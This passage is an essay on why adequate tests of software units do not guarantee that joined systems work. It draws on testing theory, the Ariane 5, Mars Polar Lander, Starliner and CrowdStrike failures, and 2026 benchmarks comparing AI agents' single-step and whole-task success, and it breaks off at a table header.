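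Developers could have looked for many of these mistakes without knowing which failure to expect. Yuan and colleagues attributed 35% of the catastrophic failures to trivial mistakes, such as error-handling code that was empty or contained only a note to finish it later. In another 23%, any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed the fault. A developer can write such a test for a single unit by replacing the real file system with a test double that returns an error. The researchers also wrote a program that searches code for the trivial mistakes. They ran it on nine systems, and developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the problems it found.

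## Why adequate tests of the units do not add up to an adequate test of the system

A developer cannot test a unit on every possible input, so she has to decide when she has tested it enough. Software engineers call a rule for deciding this an adequacy criterion. Weyuker's *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (1986) quotes a textbook complaint that the two most common rules were to stop when time ran out and to stop when every test passed. Neither rule depends on how thorough the tests are. Better criteria refer to the program's code. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once, branch coverage requires them to take both outcomes of every decision, and path coverage requires them to follow every route through the program.

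An adequate set of tests does not show that the program is correct. Weyuker argued that adding more tests to an adequate set should never make it inadequate. If adequacy required the program to pass every test, adding a test that the program fails would make the set inadequate, so under this rule only a correct program could have an adequate set. She therefore treated adequacy as a measure only of how thorough the tests are.

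### Two axioms about parts and wholes

Weyuker proposed eight axioms for criteria based on a program's code, two of which concern parts and wholes. In her notation, P;Q is the program that runs P and passes the results to Q, and P(T) is the set of results that P produces from the test set T. According to the anticomposition axiom, there are pairs of programs for which some test set T is adequate for the first and its results P(T) are adequate for the second, yet T does not adequately test the joined program. With Ad(T, P) for "T is adequate for P", this becomes:

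∃ P, Q, T: Ad(T, P) ∧ Ad(P(T), Q) ∧ ¬Ad(T, P;Q)

So tests can be thorough enough for each of two units but not for the two combined. Weyuker argues that anyone who denies this would have to let developers stop after testing the lowest-level modules, without testing how the modules work together.

An invented example shows how this happens. A shop takes no orders under £15 and gives two discounts, each handled by its own unit:

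```
P:  if the customer is a member, subtract £10 from the total
Q:  if the customer has a coupon, subtract £10 from the total
```

| Order | Total after P | Total after Q | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15, member, no coupon | £5 | £5 | Yes |
| £15, not a member, coupon | £15 | £5 | Yes |
| £15, member, coupon | £5 | −£5 | No |

The two tests follow both paths through P and both paths through Q, so they satisfy path coverage for each unit. The joined program has four paths, and the tests follow only two of them. One of the untested paths leaves the shop owing the customer £5.

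Statement and branch coverage would not reveal the gap, because the two tests run every statement and take every branch of the joined program. Weyuker counted this against both criteria, which fail the anticomposition axiom. The gap widens quickly with more units, since ten such discounts give the joined program 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths. Two orders would still cover both paths through every unit, one from a customer who qualifies for every discount and one from a customer who qualifies for none.

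Weyuker's argument about mutation analysis is more persuasive than her example for path coverage, because the path that the tests miss in that example can never run. In mutation analysis, the tester makes many small changes to a program and checks that the tests can tell each altered version from the original. When P's results are passed to Q, Q may give the same final answer for P and an altered P on every test, but not on every input. If, for example, Q only decides whether an order qualifies for free delivery, a total that is £1 too high changes the answer only for orders just below the threshold. Tests that would expose the error in P alone can therefore miss it in the joined program.

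The antidecomposition axiom runs the other way, from the whole to the parts. It holds that there exist a program P, a component Q of P and a test set T such that T is adequate for P, but the values that reach Q when P runs on T are not adequate for Q. If T′ stands for those values:

∃ P, Q, T: Ad(T, P) ∧ ¬Ad(T′, Q)

Lecture slides from the University of Maryland illustrate this with a program along these lines:

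```
read x, y
put x and y in a list
sort the list        (Q: a general sorting routine)
print the list
```

The sorting routine only ever receives lists of two items, however many pairs of numbers the tester tries. The tests may be adequate for this program, but they are little evidence of how the routine would handle a list of a thousand. In Weyuker's example, a sorting routine always receives data already in order. In the extreme case, the component sits in code that never runs, so T′, the set of inputs that reach it, is empty, and another of her axioms rules out an empty test set as adequate for any program. Good results from a whole system are therefore weak evidence about a component to be reused elsewhere.

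### Objections to the axioms

Both axioms assert only that such programs exist. Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, objected that they therefore describe the worst case and not what happens in general. Estimating how often joined units fail in practice requires fault records like those from AT&T and TrainTicket. Rosenblum also objected that the axioms cover only programs that run one after the other, whereas modern components call each other repeatedly, and that they treat adequacy as all or nothing, although testers rarely satisfy a criterion completely.

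Other critics, Hamlet and separately Zweben and Gourlay, doubted in 1989 that the axioms could separate good criteria from bad ones, as Zhu and colleagues (1997) report in *Test Coverage and Adequacy*. The axioms do distinguish between some criteria. Of the five that Weyuker examined, statement and branch coverage satisfied five axioms, while a slightly amended version of mutation analysis and one other criterion satisfied all eight.

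But some useless criteria also satisfy all eight axioms. The Maryland slides describe one called Gödel adequacy, which assigns every possible program a unique number and counts a test set as adequate if it includes the number of the program under test. A test set containing only that number is therefore always adequate, whatever the program does. In 1988 Weyuker added three axioms to exclude such criteria. One requires that renaming a program's variables not change which tests are adequate. Gödel adequacy violates this axiom because renaming changes the program's number.

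These objections limit the axioms' usefulness for choosing criteria, but they do not refute the negative result. If a criterion satisfies anticomposition, a tester cannot infer, for programs in general, that the joined system has been tested enough because its units have. To draw that inference, the tester needs more information about the particular units and how they connect.

Rosenblum proposed a definition of adequacy that uses some of this information. It counts only the inputs that the surrounding program can send to the component. Ordinary statement coverage treats a statement as covered even if the tests reach it only with inputs that the program never sends, but Rosenblum's definition treats it as untested if the program can reach it with some other input. The drawback is that the tester has to know what the program will send.

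### A failure rate holds only for the inputs that produced it

Even a tester who covers the right inputs may cover them in the wrong proportions. Her estimate of how often the component fails may then be wrong, because the failure rate depends on the component's operational profile, the distribution of inputs it receives in use. Hamlet, Mason and Woit (2001) describe the resulting dilemma. The developer cannot know how others will use a component, so she cannot certify it for every use. But if every buyer has to certify it again, ready-made components lose much of their appeal.

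Suppose a component that reads postal addresses fails on 10% of foreign addresses and never on domestic ones. The developer tests it on a sample in which 1% of the addresses are foreign. A company then connects it to a unit that prepares customs forms, and 40% of the addresses from that unit are foreign.

| Addresses | Component fails on | Share of test inputs | Share of inputs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
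| Foreign | 10% | 1% | 40% |
| Domestic | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.1% | 4% |

The failure rate is forty times as high in use (0.40 × 10% = 4%) as in the test (0.01 × 10% = 0.1%), although nobody has changed the component and the developer measured it correctly. In 1,000 tests from her sample, the chance of seeing no failures at all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. More tests from the same sample would make her estimate of 0.1% more precise but no closer to 4%.

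In *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, an earlier paper, Hamlet and his co-authors contrast software with mechanical parts. A manufacturer can state how long a bearing will last without knowing which machine it will go into, as long as the load and temperature stay within a stated range. They propose a similar data sheet for software. The developer divides the possible inputs into classes and measures the failure rate *f* in each one separately. The buyer estimates the share *h* of inputs that will fall into each class and calculates:

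failure rate in use = *h*₁*f*₁ + *h*₂*f*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*f*ₙ

With this method the developer might test 500 foreign addresses and see about 50 failures, and the customs company could work out its 4% failure rate before buying.

The formula assumes that inputs within a class are spread evenly, because users can rarely estimate anything finer than the share of each class. But Hamlet and colleagues warn that the inputs one component sends another can be "very spikey", concentrated on a few values. If every foreign address from the customs unit came from one country whose format the component could not read, the component would fail 40% of the time, whereas it would never fail if they all came from countries it handled well. Smaller classes reduce this uncertainty, but the developer has to guess which distinctions will matter to buyers she has not met.

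Another approach is to look for a bound on the failure rate that still holds when the software is used differently. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, starts from a worst-case bound and adjusts it for how much more often each segment of code runs under the new pattern of use. In some cases he can derive a bound that holds for any pattern of use. Such a bound is safe to rely on, though it may be far above the failure rate that most users experience.

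### From component figures to a system figure

The buyer still has to find out what share of inputs falls into each class. Hamlet and colleagues do this by running the first component on sample inputs and counting how many of its outputs fall into each of the second component's classes.

In their example, component A takes a whole number *x* and computes √|*x* − 13|, and component B takes the result as its input. A's failure rate, calculated from its data sheet and expected inputs, is about 0.4%. The table shows what happens to B.

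| Values reaching B | B's failure rate | Share of A's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | 10% | 0% |
| 1 to 10 | 0% | 10.2% |
| 11 to 100 | 0% | 14.1% |
| Above 100 | 2% | 75.7% |

B therefore fails on about 1.5% of the inputs it gets from A. A tester who had drawn a quarter of her inputs from each class would have measured 3%, so B does better on A's outputs than that test would suggest. Multiplying the two success rates gives about 98.1% for the pair. (The paper gives 88.3% because it treats one class on which A never fails as one on which A always fails.) The sample also missed *x* = 13, for which A outputs exactly 0, a value in B's worst class. That hardly matters if 13 is rare, but it would matter a great deal if users often entered it.

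Multiplying components' success rates assumes that they fail independently, and Hamlet and colleagues give several reasons why they may not. If component A calls component B and needs its answer, A's measured failures already include B's, so multiplying counts them twice. Hamlet and colleagues avoid this by treating the code before the call and the code after it as separate components. If A is faulty, it may also send B a different mix of inputs than a correct A would. Backup components that do the same job may not fail independently either. If two versions of a program each failed on 1% of inputs independently, both would fail on only 0.01%. But Hamlet and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which the gain was smaller, because separately written versions tended to fail on the same inputs.

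The theory had little empirical support when the earlier paper appeared. The paper describes one preliminary experiment with a Unix text-search program as promising, and predicts that further experiments will show disagreements between calculated and measured reliability.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Under some conditions, facts about the parts do imply a fact about the whole. Computer scientists express these conditions through assume-guarantee reasoning, which they have used since the early 1980s to verify programs whose parts run at the same time. They describe each component by an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that it meets whenever the assumption holds. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that component M guarantees G if A is true. In its simplest form the rule has two premises:

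1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨B⟩
2. ⟨B⟩ M₂ ⟨C⟩

Conclusion: ⟨A⟩ M₁ and M₂ together ⟨C⟩

Two components fit together when the first guarantees what the second assumes. In the shop, the coupon unit keeps the total at zero or above only if it receives at least £10, but the membership unit, given an order of at least £15, guarantees only £5. Anyone who wrote down these two conditions would see the mismatch without running either unit. If the shop raised its minimum order to £20, the membership unit would guarantee £10 and the rule would apply. No customer could then end up with a negative total, and confirming this would not require testing all four paths.

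The rule can be used to prove only properties that someone has written down. With the £20 minimum, a member with a coupon gets £20 of goods free. This satisfies every guarantee, but the shop's owner may not have wanted it.

The premises must also hold when the components run together. A guarantee that M₁ meets alone may fail in the combined system if M₂ can overwrite M₁'s data, as happens in shared-state faults. The verifier therefore has to show either that M₁ meets its guarantee whatever M₂ does, or that M₂ never changes M₁'s data.

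Two components often depend on each other, which makes reasoning from their guarantees to the system's behaviour circular. If each of two servers is guaranteed to send a message once it has received one from the other, both can meet their guarantees by waiting forever, so we cannot conclude that any message will arrive. Circular reasoning does work for guarantees that nothing bad happens, provided that both guarantees hold at the start and each component's guarantee at one step depends only on the other's behaviour at earlier steps. Under these conditions, if the guarantees have held up to one step, they also hold at the next.

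Engineers usually have test results instead of proofs, and a weaker rule applies to those. Suppose M₁ breaks its guarantee in at most 1% of runs, and M₂ fails in at most 2% of runs when its assumption holds. The system then fails in at most 3% of runs, even if the failures are not independent, because it can fail only if M₁ breaks its guarantee or M₂ fails when its assumption holds. However, the 2% must be measured on the inputs that M₁ actually sends. Writing down assumptions does not by itself solve the problem of the operational profile, because an assumption defines which inputs are allowed but not how common each one is.

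### Nearly decomposable systems

Most systems have no written guarantees for their parts, but tests of the parts can still be informative about some of these systems. Herbert Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), called such systems nearly decomposable. The interactions within each part are strong, and those between parts are weak but not negligible. Each part behaves almost as it would alone over a short period, but over a long period it also depends on the other parts, though only on their overall state.

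Simon's illustration was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that temperature differences between cubicles in the same room halve every hour, while differences between rooms shrink by 2% an hour. After seven hours, less than 1% of a difference between cubicles remains, but 87% of a difference between rooms does. Someone who had studied only one room could forecast its temperature that evening fairly well. After 200 hours, less than 2% of the difference between rooms remains, so a forecast for the following week would also need the temperatures of the other rooms, though one reading from each would be enough.

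The same tests of a part can predict performance on the whole well over a short run but poorly over a long one. Tasks with low organization resemble short runs in this respect, since learners lose little by practising the components separately.

Software often breaks the pattern, because a small exchange between units can have a large effect. A slightly warmer room warms its neighbour slightly, but a single empty value passed from one unit to another can turn an approval into a refusal. Counting the connections between units is therefore a poor way to judge how far tests of the units can be trusted. Jin and Offutt (1995), in *Integration Testing Based on Software Couplings*, instead classify connections by kind, with twelve levels of coupling that range from units that share nothing to units that pass on data they never use themselves. They distinguish, for example, between a value that the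 receiving unit only calculates with and a value that determines which branch it takes.

They also turn the levels into tests. For each value that one unit passes to another, the tester must run the program from the last place where the first unit sets the value to each place where the second may first use it. On the one program they tried, this approach found more faults with fewer tests than an established method based on the specification. They cite an experiment by Troy and Zweben in which coupling was a good indicator of the number of faults, but the experiment relied on subjective readings of design documents.

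### What can be checked before the whole exists

Developers can check whether a component meets its guarantee by testing or proving it alone. They can check whether one component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption on paper, before anyone writes the code. This second check takes the least effort and would have caught the discount fault, but it requires someone to write the assumptions down, and few interfaces between large systems have a formal description.

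The operational profile is harder to check. A buyer who has the earlier components can run them and see what inputs reach the later ones, but Hamlet and colleagues concede that a tool for doing so would do "almost all the work" of running a small random test on the finished system. The buyer also needs to know what users will enter at the start, which can usually only be estimated. An evaluator who writes the starting point for each step of an AI system's task by hand is also choosing the profile. To measure the real one, she has to let the system do the earlier steps.

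Near-decomposability is the hardest condition to establish in advance. Designers can list the connections they planned and classify them as Jin and Offutt do. But two units may compete for the same memory, or one may slow down when the other is busy, and neither effect appears in the design or in a test of one unit. Engineers usually discover such connections only when they run the units together under a realistic load.

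## Four failures traced back through their test records

If engineers never run the joined system under realistic conditions, its first day of use is the first realistic test of the whole. That test went badly in each of the four cases below, and investigators went back through the records to find out which tests the parts had passed and which tests nobody had run.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after its main engine started, it swerved off course and broke up. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which senses the rocket's motion and sends its position and angle to the main computer. The rocket carried two identical units, one as a backup. Their software was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked.

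One program in the unit aligned it before launch. The program had no use after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds, because on earlier Arianes this let the launch team restart a late countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers preferred not to change software that worked.

The program calculated a number that rose with the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it to a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large. The specification required the unit to shut down after any error of this kind. The backup stopped first, and the active unit stopped a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The active unit then sent a diagnostic code, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer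 swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The supplier had tested the inertial unit rigorously by itself, in conditions harsher than Ariane 5 was expected to meet. But nobody had tested it on Ariane 5's flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave the flight path out of the unit's specification. Engineers also simulated many complete flights on the ground, with much of the real equipment connected. They replaced both inertial units with software that imitated their output, so these whole-system tests left out the part that later failed.

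The original plan was to include the real units, but the project reversed it in 1992 for four reasons. The units had already passed their own tests. Artificial input signals would have made their measurements less precise than the navigation tests needed. Engineers could make a model fail on demand, but not the real equipment. The units worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulator in steps of six, which made them hard to connect.

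Lions and colleagues accept these reasons as technically valid but think the decision was wrong, because the simulation was also supposed to show that the whole system worked for this rocket. They would have accepted less precision to show that. The double was better for testing navigation accuracy, but it did not shut down when a number grew too large, which was the behaviour that mattered in the flight. A double's fidelity therefore has to be judged separately for each purpose.

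There is unusually strong evidence that the missing test would have exposed the fault. After the accident, investigators ran the real unit's software on a computer with the flight's trajectory data, and it failed in the same way.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. To save money, the project had not equipped it to send data during the descent, so investigators inferred the cause from the design and from tests on the ground. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, lists seven plausible causes. The board had "little doubt" that the descent engines had shut down too early.

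The lander unfolded its three legs about 1,500 metres above the ground. Each leg had a sensor to detect contact with the surface, and the jolt of unfolding usually set off a false signal lasting between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing. It could not shut down the engines above 40 metres, but it stored the false landing. At 40 metres it confirmed that no sensor was stuck, read the stored value and turned the engines off. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

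Several groups had each done part of the work correctly. Mechanical engineers tested the legs and recorded the false signals. Two weeks after one such test, in June 1997, the software team went through the landing code line by line, but without the engineer responsible for the sensors. The unit tests checked the written software requirements, which omitted the system requirement that the lander must not use the sensor data until it was close to the ground, so nobody tested for it. The team did test a sensor that was stuck on, and the software correctly ignored it. JPL says this gave the engineers some confidence that the software worked.

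In June 1998 the team came close to doing the right test when they unfolded the legs on the real spacecraft with the landing code running. But the sensors were wired wrongly because of a mistake in a drawing, so the computer received no signal from them. Technicians discovered this when they pushed up on the feet and nothing happened. They corrected the wiring, pushed again and got the right response, but they did not unfold the legs again.

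A single repeat in 1998 would probably, but not certainly, have caught the fault. A 12-millisecond signal covers two readings taken 10 milliseconds apart only about 20% of the time, and a 16-millisecond signal about 60% of the time. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded all three legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, at Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one signal would have shut down the engines.

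More than fifty JPL experts had reviewed the landing before the spacecraft arrived. They listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them. An engineer testing the 2001 lander found the fault when he accidentally pressed the touchdown simulation button too early. He let go, and was surprised when the engines shut down anyway. The fix was one line of code that reset the stored value. CBS News reported that engineers could have sent a software patch before the spacecraft arrived if they had known about the problem.

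### Starliner

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first orbital flight, in December 2019, carried no crew. According to NASA, Starliner took the time from its Atlas V rocket before the last phase of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct launch time, so the capsule's clock was wrong by about 11 hours. After separating from the rocket, the capsule carried out manoeuvres for the wrong point in the mission and could not reach the station.

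This led engineers to look for other software faults while the capsule was still in orbit. They found one in the commands for discarding the service module, which holds the main engines and is dropped before Starliner returns to Earth. According to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), the fault would have made the module collide with the capsule. The team corrected the commands before the landing, which succeeded.

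Boeing had done a great deal of testing but had divided the mission into short pieces, a method called segmentation. Each piece could start from correct conditions, so a test that began after separation from the rocket could start with the right time already on the clock. Running the whole mission from launch to docking would have taken about 25 continuous hours, according to SpaceWar's *Boeing says longer Starliner software tests could have prevented flight failure*.

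Boeing also tested the software with an emulator, a computer imitation of the service module, because the real module was at another site for a thruster test that Boeing had scheduled for the same time. The emulator was faulty and did not reveal the wrong commands.

Less is public about this case than about the previous two. The final investigation made 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation, but the full list is proprietary, according to Universe Today's *NASA has a Pretty Big Checklist for Boeing to Fix on Starliner*. Outsiders can't check how much of the testing record supports the claim that a longer test would have found the clock error. The claim is plausible, though, because the error would have occurred in any launch simulation that used the rocket's real countdown timing.

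### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed what Microsoft estimated were about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike published its analysis of the cause that August.

The company updates the software's two parts separately. It rarely changes the sensor, a program that runs deep inside Windows, but often changes the small files of detection rules, which describe new kinds of attack. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule that could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

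The mismatch went unnoticed for five months. CrowdStrike tested the new type of rule in March and released several rules of that type without trouble. In all of them, the 21st condition was a wildcard, which accepts any value, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value for that condition. The sensor tried to read a 21st item that did not exist, and because it runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed.

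Before release, each rule went through a program that checks rules for errors. That program was also written to expect that the sensor would receive 21 values, so it passed the new rule. The shop programmer's test had the same flaw, because she tested her function against her own wrong idea of what an empty credit limit meant. CrowdStrike did not first load the finished file on an ordinary Windows computer, because it relied on the checking program, the March test and the earlier successful releases. It also sent the file to all its customers at once. Of the four failures, this one would have been the easiest to catch, because affected computers crashed almost as soon as they used the rule.

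### Parts that break and parts that fail together

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, a part breaks or stops doing what its designers required, as when a valve sticks. In a component interaction accident, each part does what its designers required, but the combination is dangerous. Better parts prevent only the first kind, because in the second every part already meets its requirements.

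In the loss of Mars Polar Lander, one of Leveson's examples, the legs unfolded correctly, the sensors gave the brief signal typical of their type, and the software met its written requirements. On Ariane 5, the inertial unit shut down after an error, as its specification required, and Lions and colleagues describe the result as two healthy units being switched off. The backup did not help because it ran the same software on the same data. Backups protect against random breakdowns, and the inquiry found that the Ariane programme had planned almost entirely for those.

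The distinction depends on which requirements one uses as the standard. The lander's software met the software requirements but violated the system requirements, because a sentence in the system requirements had been left out of the software requirements. By the system requirements, the software was a faulty component.

The other two cases are even less clear. The CrowdStrike sensor and rule type were written for different numbers of values, which is an interface fault, but a careful programmer would also have made the sensor check the list's length before reading from it. Starliner's wrong disposal commands look like an ordinary error inside one component, but the tests missed them because only the real service module or an accurate emulator could have shown they were wrong.

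Leveson's distinction is therefore more useful for deciding how to prevent accidents than for classifying them. For each fault, an engineer can ask whether more testing of the faulty part against its existing specification would have found it. For the lander and Ariane 5, it would not have, because someone first had to notice that the specification left out something about the rest of the system.

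### Testing in the configuration of use

Investigators drew much the same lesson from the three spacecraft. JPL's board recommended that the laboratory reinforce the rule "test as you fly, and fly as you test", which means testing the system in the configuration and sequence of events it will meet in use. The board wanted any project that had to depart from this rule to find another check, such as an independent review, and to report the departure to senior managers. Lions and colleagues asked for complete simulations, with as much real equipment as possible, before every mission. The Starliner investigators asked for an end-to-end test before each flight.

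A company that can update its software remotely has a cheaper option. It can send the update to a small number of computers first, watch what happens, and then widen the release. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after July 2024. The first customers to receive an update still bear the risk, but there are far fewer of them than in a full release.

Testing the whole system is slow, so engineers can run only a few cases and may choose the wrong ones. At 25 hours a run, the length of Starliner's launch-to-docking test, covering all 1,024 paths through a program with ten yes-or-no choices would take nearly three years.

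Mars Polar Lander had a second software fault that its tests missed. The lander was supposed to switch to its backup receiver if it received no commands for a set period. After landing, though, the software started this countdown only once it had received a command, so the countdown could not have triggered a switch if the main receiver had failed during the descent. The team ran several tests that covered the landing and the period after it, but in each one they sent the lander commands after touchdown to set up the test, so they never tested the one situation in which the fault mattered. Investigators found the fault after the loss by working backwards from possible failures. It probably did not affect the outcome, because the main receiver is unlikely to have failed during the descent. If it had, a separate sequence could in some cases have switched receivers a few days later.

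Some whole-system tests are impossible or destroy the thing being tested. No laboratory can reproduce a rocket's sustained acceleration in all three directions, so any laboratory test of the inertial unit would have needed some artificial signals. Mars Polar Lander carried two small probes, called Deep Space 2, designed to hit the ground at about 200 metres per second. The project planned to smash a complete, powered probe into a target, but cancelled the test, partly because the probe was more useful for tests that did not destroy it.

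Whole-system tests can also fail when the software under test has no fault. Suppose a test needs twenty services to respond, and each is available 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one will be unavailable in about 10% of runs (1 − 0.995²⁰), and the test will fail. Engineers who see many false alarms start to rerun failed tests until they pass, and can then miss a real but intermittent fault, such as the lander's false signal.

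Finally, when a whole system fails, it is often hard to tell which part caused the failure. After NASA lost both Deep Space 2 probes, the review board named four plausible causes, including a bounce on impact and a battery failure, and could not choose between them. The Ariane 5 inquiry had better evidence because investigators recovered both inertial units from the debris near the launch pad and could read from their memory what had gone wrong.

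For these reasons, engineers keep both kinds of test. Unit tests are quick, can be run on thousands of inputs, and point to the faulty part. Whole-system tests can find faults that unit tests can't. After the Starliner flight, Boeing said it would keep testing in small pieces and add full runs from launch to docking and from undocking to landing.

A whole-system test also has to be valid. The lander's leg test of June 1998 used the real spacecraft and software, but a wiring mistake made it invalid. JPL's board concluded that engineers must rerun a test if it turns out to have been flawed or if anyone changes the hardware or software involved.

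### What accidents can and cannot show

These four cases are famous because they failed, so they can't show how often systems with tested parts fail when joined. Suppose a thousand projects skip their whole-system test. Whether ten of them fail or nine hundred, every accident report will mention a skipped test. Estimating the failure rate requires records that also cover the successes, or at least all the faults in a project, such as the AT&T and TrainTicket data.

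The reports contain hints that skipped tests are common and usually harmless. JPL's board listed 45 functions that a prudent project would verify before a Mars landing. It rated the checks on 44 of them and found 14 inadequate, including the checks on the touchdown sensors. If the engines did shut down at 40 metres, about ten of the other inadequately checked functions, such as heat shield separation and steering stability, had already come into play and must have worked well enough to get the lander that far. They may have had little margin, however, and one success is weak evidence that a function is reliable.

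Most of the faults that engineers catch also leave no public record. Lions and colleagues remark that reviews in a programme the size of Ariane 5 deal with thousands of problems before flight. NASA classed the Starliner flight as a "high visibility close call", a label it had used about 24 times since 2004, but that figure covers many kinds of incident and comes without a number of flights to compare it with.

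Hindsight makes the missing test look more obvious than it was, as it does with the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. The engineers' four reasons for leaving the inertial units out of the Ariane simulation were sound at the time, and the project must have left out many other tests for equally good reasons with no ill effect.

The cases do establish that the gap can occur, even in projects with large budgets and experienced staff, since one well-documented example is enough to show that. They also show how it occurs. In each case, someone had replaced, omitted or misconnected a part where two groups' work met, or had tried it only with easy inputs. The tests that passed relied on the same assumption as the fault.

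### Failure as delay

In all four cases, engineers corrected the fault once they found it. The table shows how long it took for the joined system to work.

| Failure | Correction | Time until the joined system worked |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, June 1996 | Stop the alignment program at lift-off | 17 months to the next launch, 28 to the first full success |
| Mars Polar Lander, December 1999 | One added line of code | Almost 8½ years |
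| Starliner, December 2019 | Corrected clock and disposal commands | 29 months to a docking without crew |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Withdraw the file, then supply the missing value | 78 minutes to withdraw, about 10 days until some 99% of computers were back |

The corrections were small. Most of the time went on diagnosis, looking for similar faults elsewhere, and waiting for the next opportunity. The lander is the extreme case. Engineers had corrected the code by early 2000, but the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reported that the corrected lander might not fly until 2003 or later. NASA eventually sent it to Mars as Phoenix, which landed in May 2008. The length of a delay therefore depends much more on the cost of another attempt than on how hard the fault is to fix. CrowdStrike could send out a new file within minutes, whereas NASA had to pay for another mission.

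Correcting one fault also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the system works. Ariane 5's second flight, in October 1997, had an unrelated problem with the rocket's roll and left its payload in too low an orbit. Starliner docked with the station in May 2022, but when it first carried astronauts, in 2024, thruster problems led NASA to bring the crew home on another company's spacecraft. NASA later classed that flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026), investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in qualification testing and the programme's culture.

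A failure is a delay only if someone can find out what went wrong and has the means and the will to try again. Deep Space 2 met neither condition, because its probes sent back no data and NASA never flew them again.

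## AI agents on single steps and on whole tasks

An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web service or a robot's controls, and reading the results. Researchers can run an agent on a simulated task hundreds of times and also test it on each step separately. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured agents on both single steps and whole tasks. In some, agents succeeded at the whole task much more often than the independence baseline (the product of the step success rates) predicts, and in others much less often.

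### Twenty steps on simulated web services

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) at the software company Postman tested 19 models on simulated web services. They generated 13 services, eleven of them with a full sequence of 20 steps, and made some steps depend on information from earlier ones. In a typical step, the service refuses a request, and the agent might have to renew an expired access token, repeat the request and report the value that comes back. Every model had five attempts at each step alone and at chains of up to 20 steps.

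GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single steps. If the steps failed independently, it would have completed about 35% of the 20-step chains (0.949²⁰), but it completed 72.7%. The uncertainty is large because there were only eleven chains of that length, though even the lower end of the 90% confidence interval, 45.5%, is above 35%.

One of the two explanations Wan and colleagues offer is that the grader checks the answer to the last step and the earlier results that matter to it, but not every step. An agent can therefore pass a 20-step chain without doing all 20 steps. In the nine services that at least one model could complete, half of the successful runs used 14 tool calls or fewer. If failures were independent and occurred at GPT-5.5's rate, the success rate on a six-step chain would be 73%, so the comparison depends heavily on how many steps the grader effectively checks.

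A model's failures also cluster in the same runs, because a model that copes with the early steps on one service tends to cope with the later ones. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from clustering and how much from grading. Recovery from errors can also lift a whole-task score above the baseline, but Wan and colleagues do not list it as a cause. The single-step tests already reward some recovery, because each step starts with something that has gone wrong.

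Averaging may also contribute to the figure for GPT-5.5. Suppose a model passes 90% of steps on half the services and 99.8% on the other half, for an average of 94.9%. Even if steps failed independently, it would complete 12% of the 20-step chains on the hard services and 96% on the easy ones, or 54% overall. Wan and colleagues avoid this problem in their main comparison by calculating the baseline separately for each model and service. Across all models and the nine services, the baseline was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%. For two-step chains, the baseline and observed rate were both about 84%.

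Two of the nine services accounted for most of the failures. Agents there usually brought the service to the correct final state but reported the answer wrongly, for example by leaving out a field. Based on the published counts, the models completed about 92% of the 20-step chains on the other seven services, almost the same as their 93% on single steps. Adding steps therefore lowered the success rate only slightly by itself. Longer chains did worse because they were more likely to include a point where nearly every run failed.

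No model completed the 20-step chain on either of the two remaining services. The instructions for these chains condensed the whole job into one goal, and the grader checked intermediate steps that the goal did not mention. Every step had passed its own checks before the researchers joined them. This looks like an interface fault in the test, although Wan and colleagues leave open whether the tasks were too hard. Without these two services, GPT-5.5's score rises from 72.7% to 88.9%. Anyone who compares performance on parts and wholes therefore has to check the joined test as well as the separate steps.

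Each model passed between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but the share passed on all five attempts ranged from 42% to 86% across models. An agent's best result can therefore be quite different from its typical result.

### A robot that finishes a step facing the wrong way

In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues at Apple report the opposite result. They trained a humanoid robot in simulated homes to do six tasks, such as walking to a named object, stepping through a half-open door and pushing a box, and then chained some of them together. The table compares the robot's success rates on the chains with the product of its success rates on the separate tasks, in per cent.

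| Chain | Simulation: product of parts | Simulation: observed | Real homes: product of parts | Real homes: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
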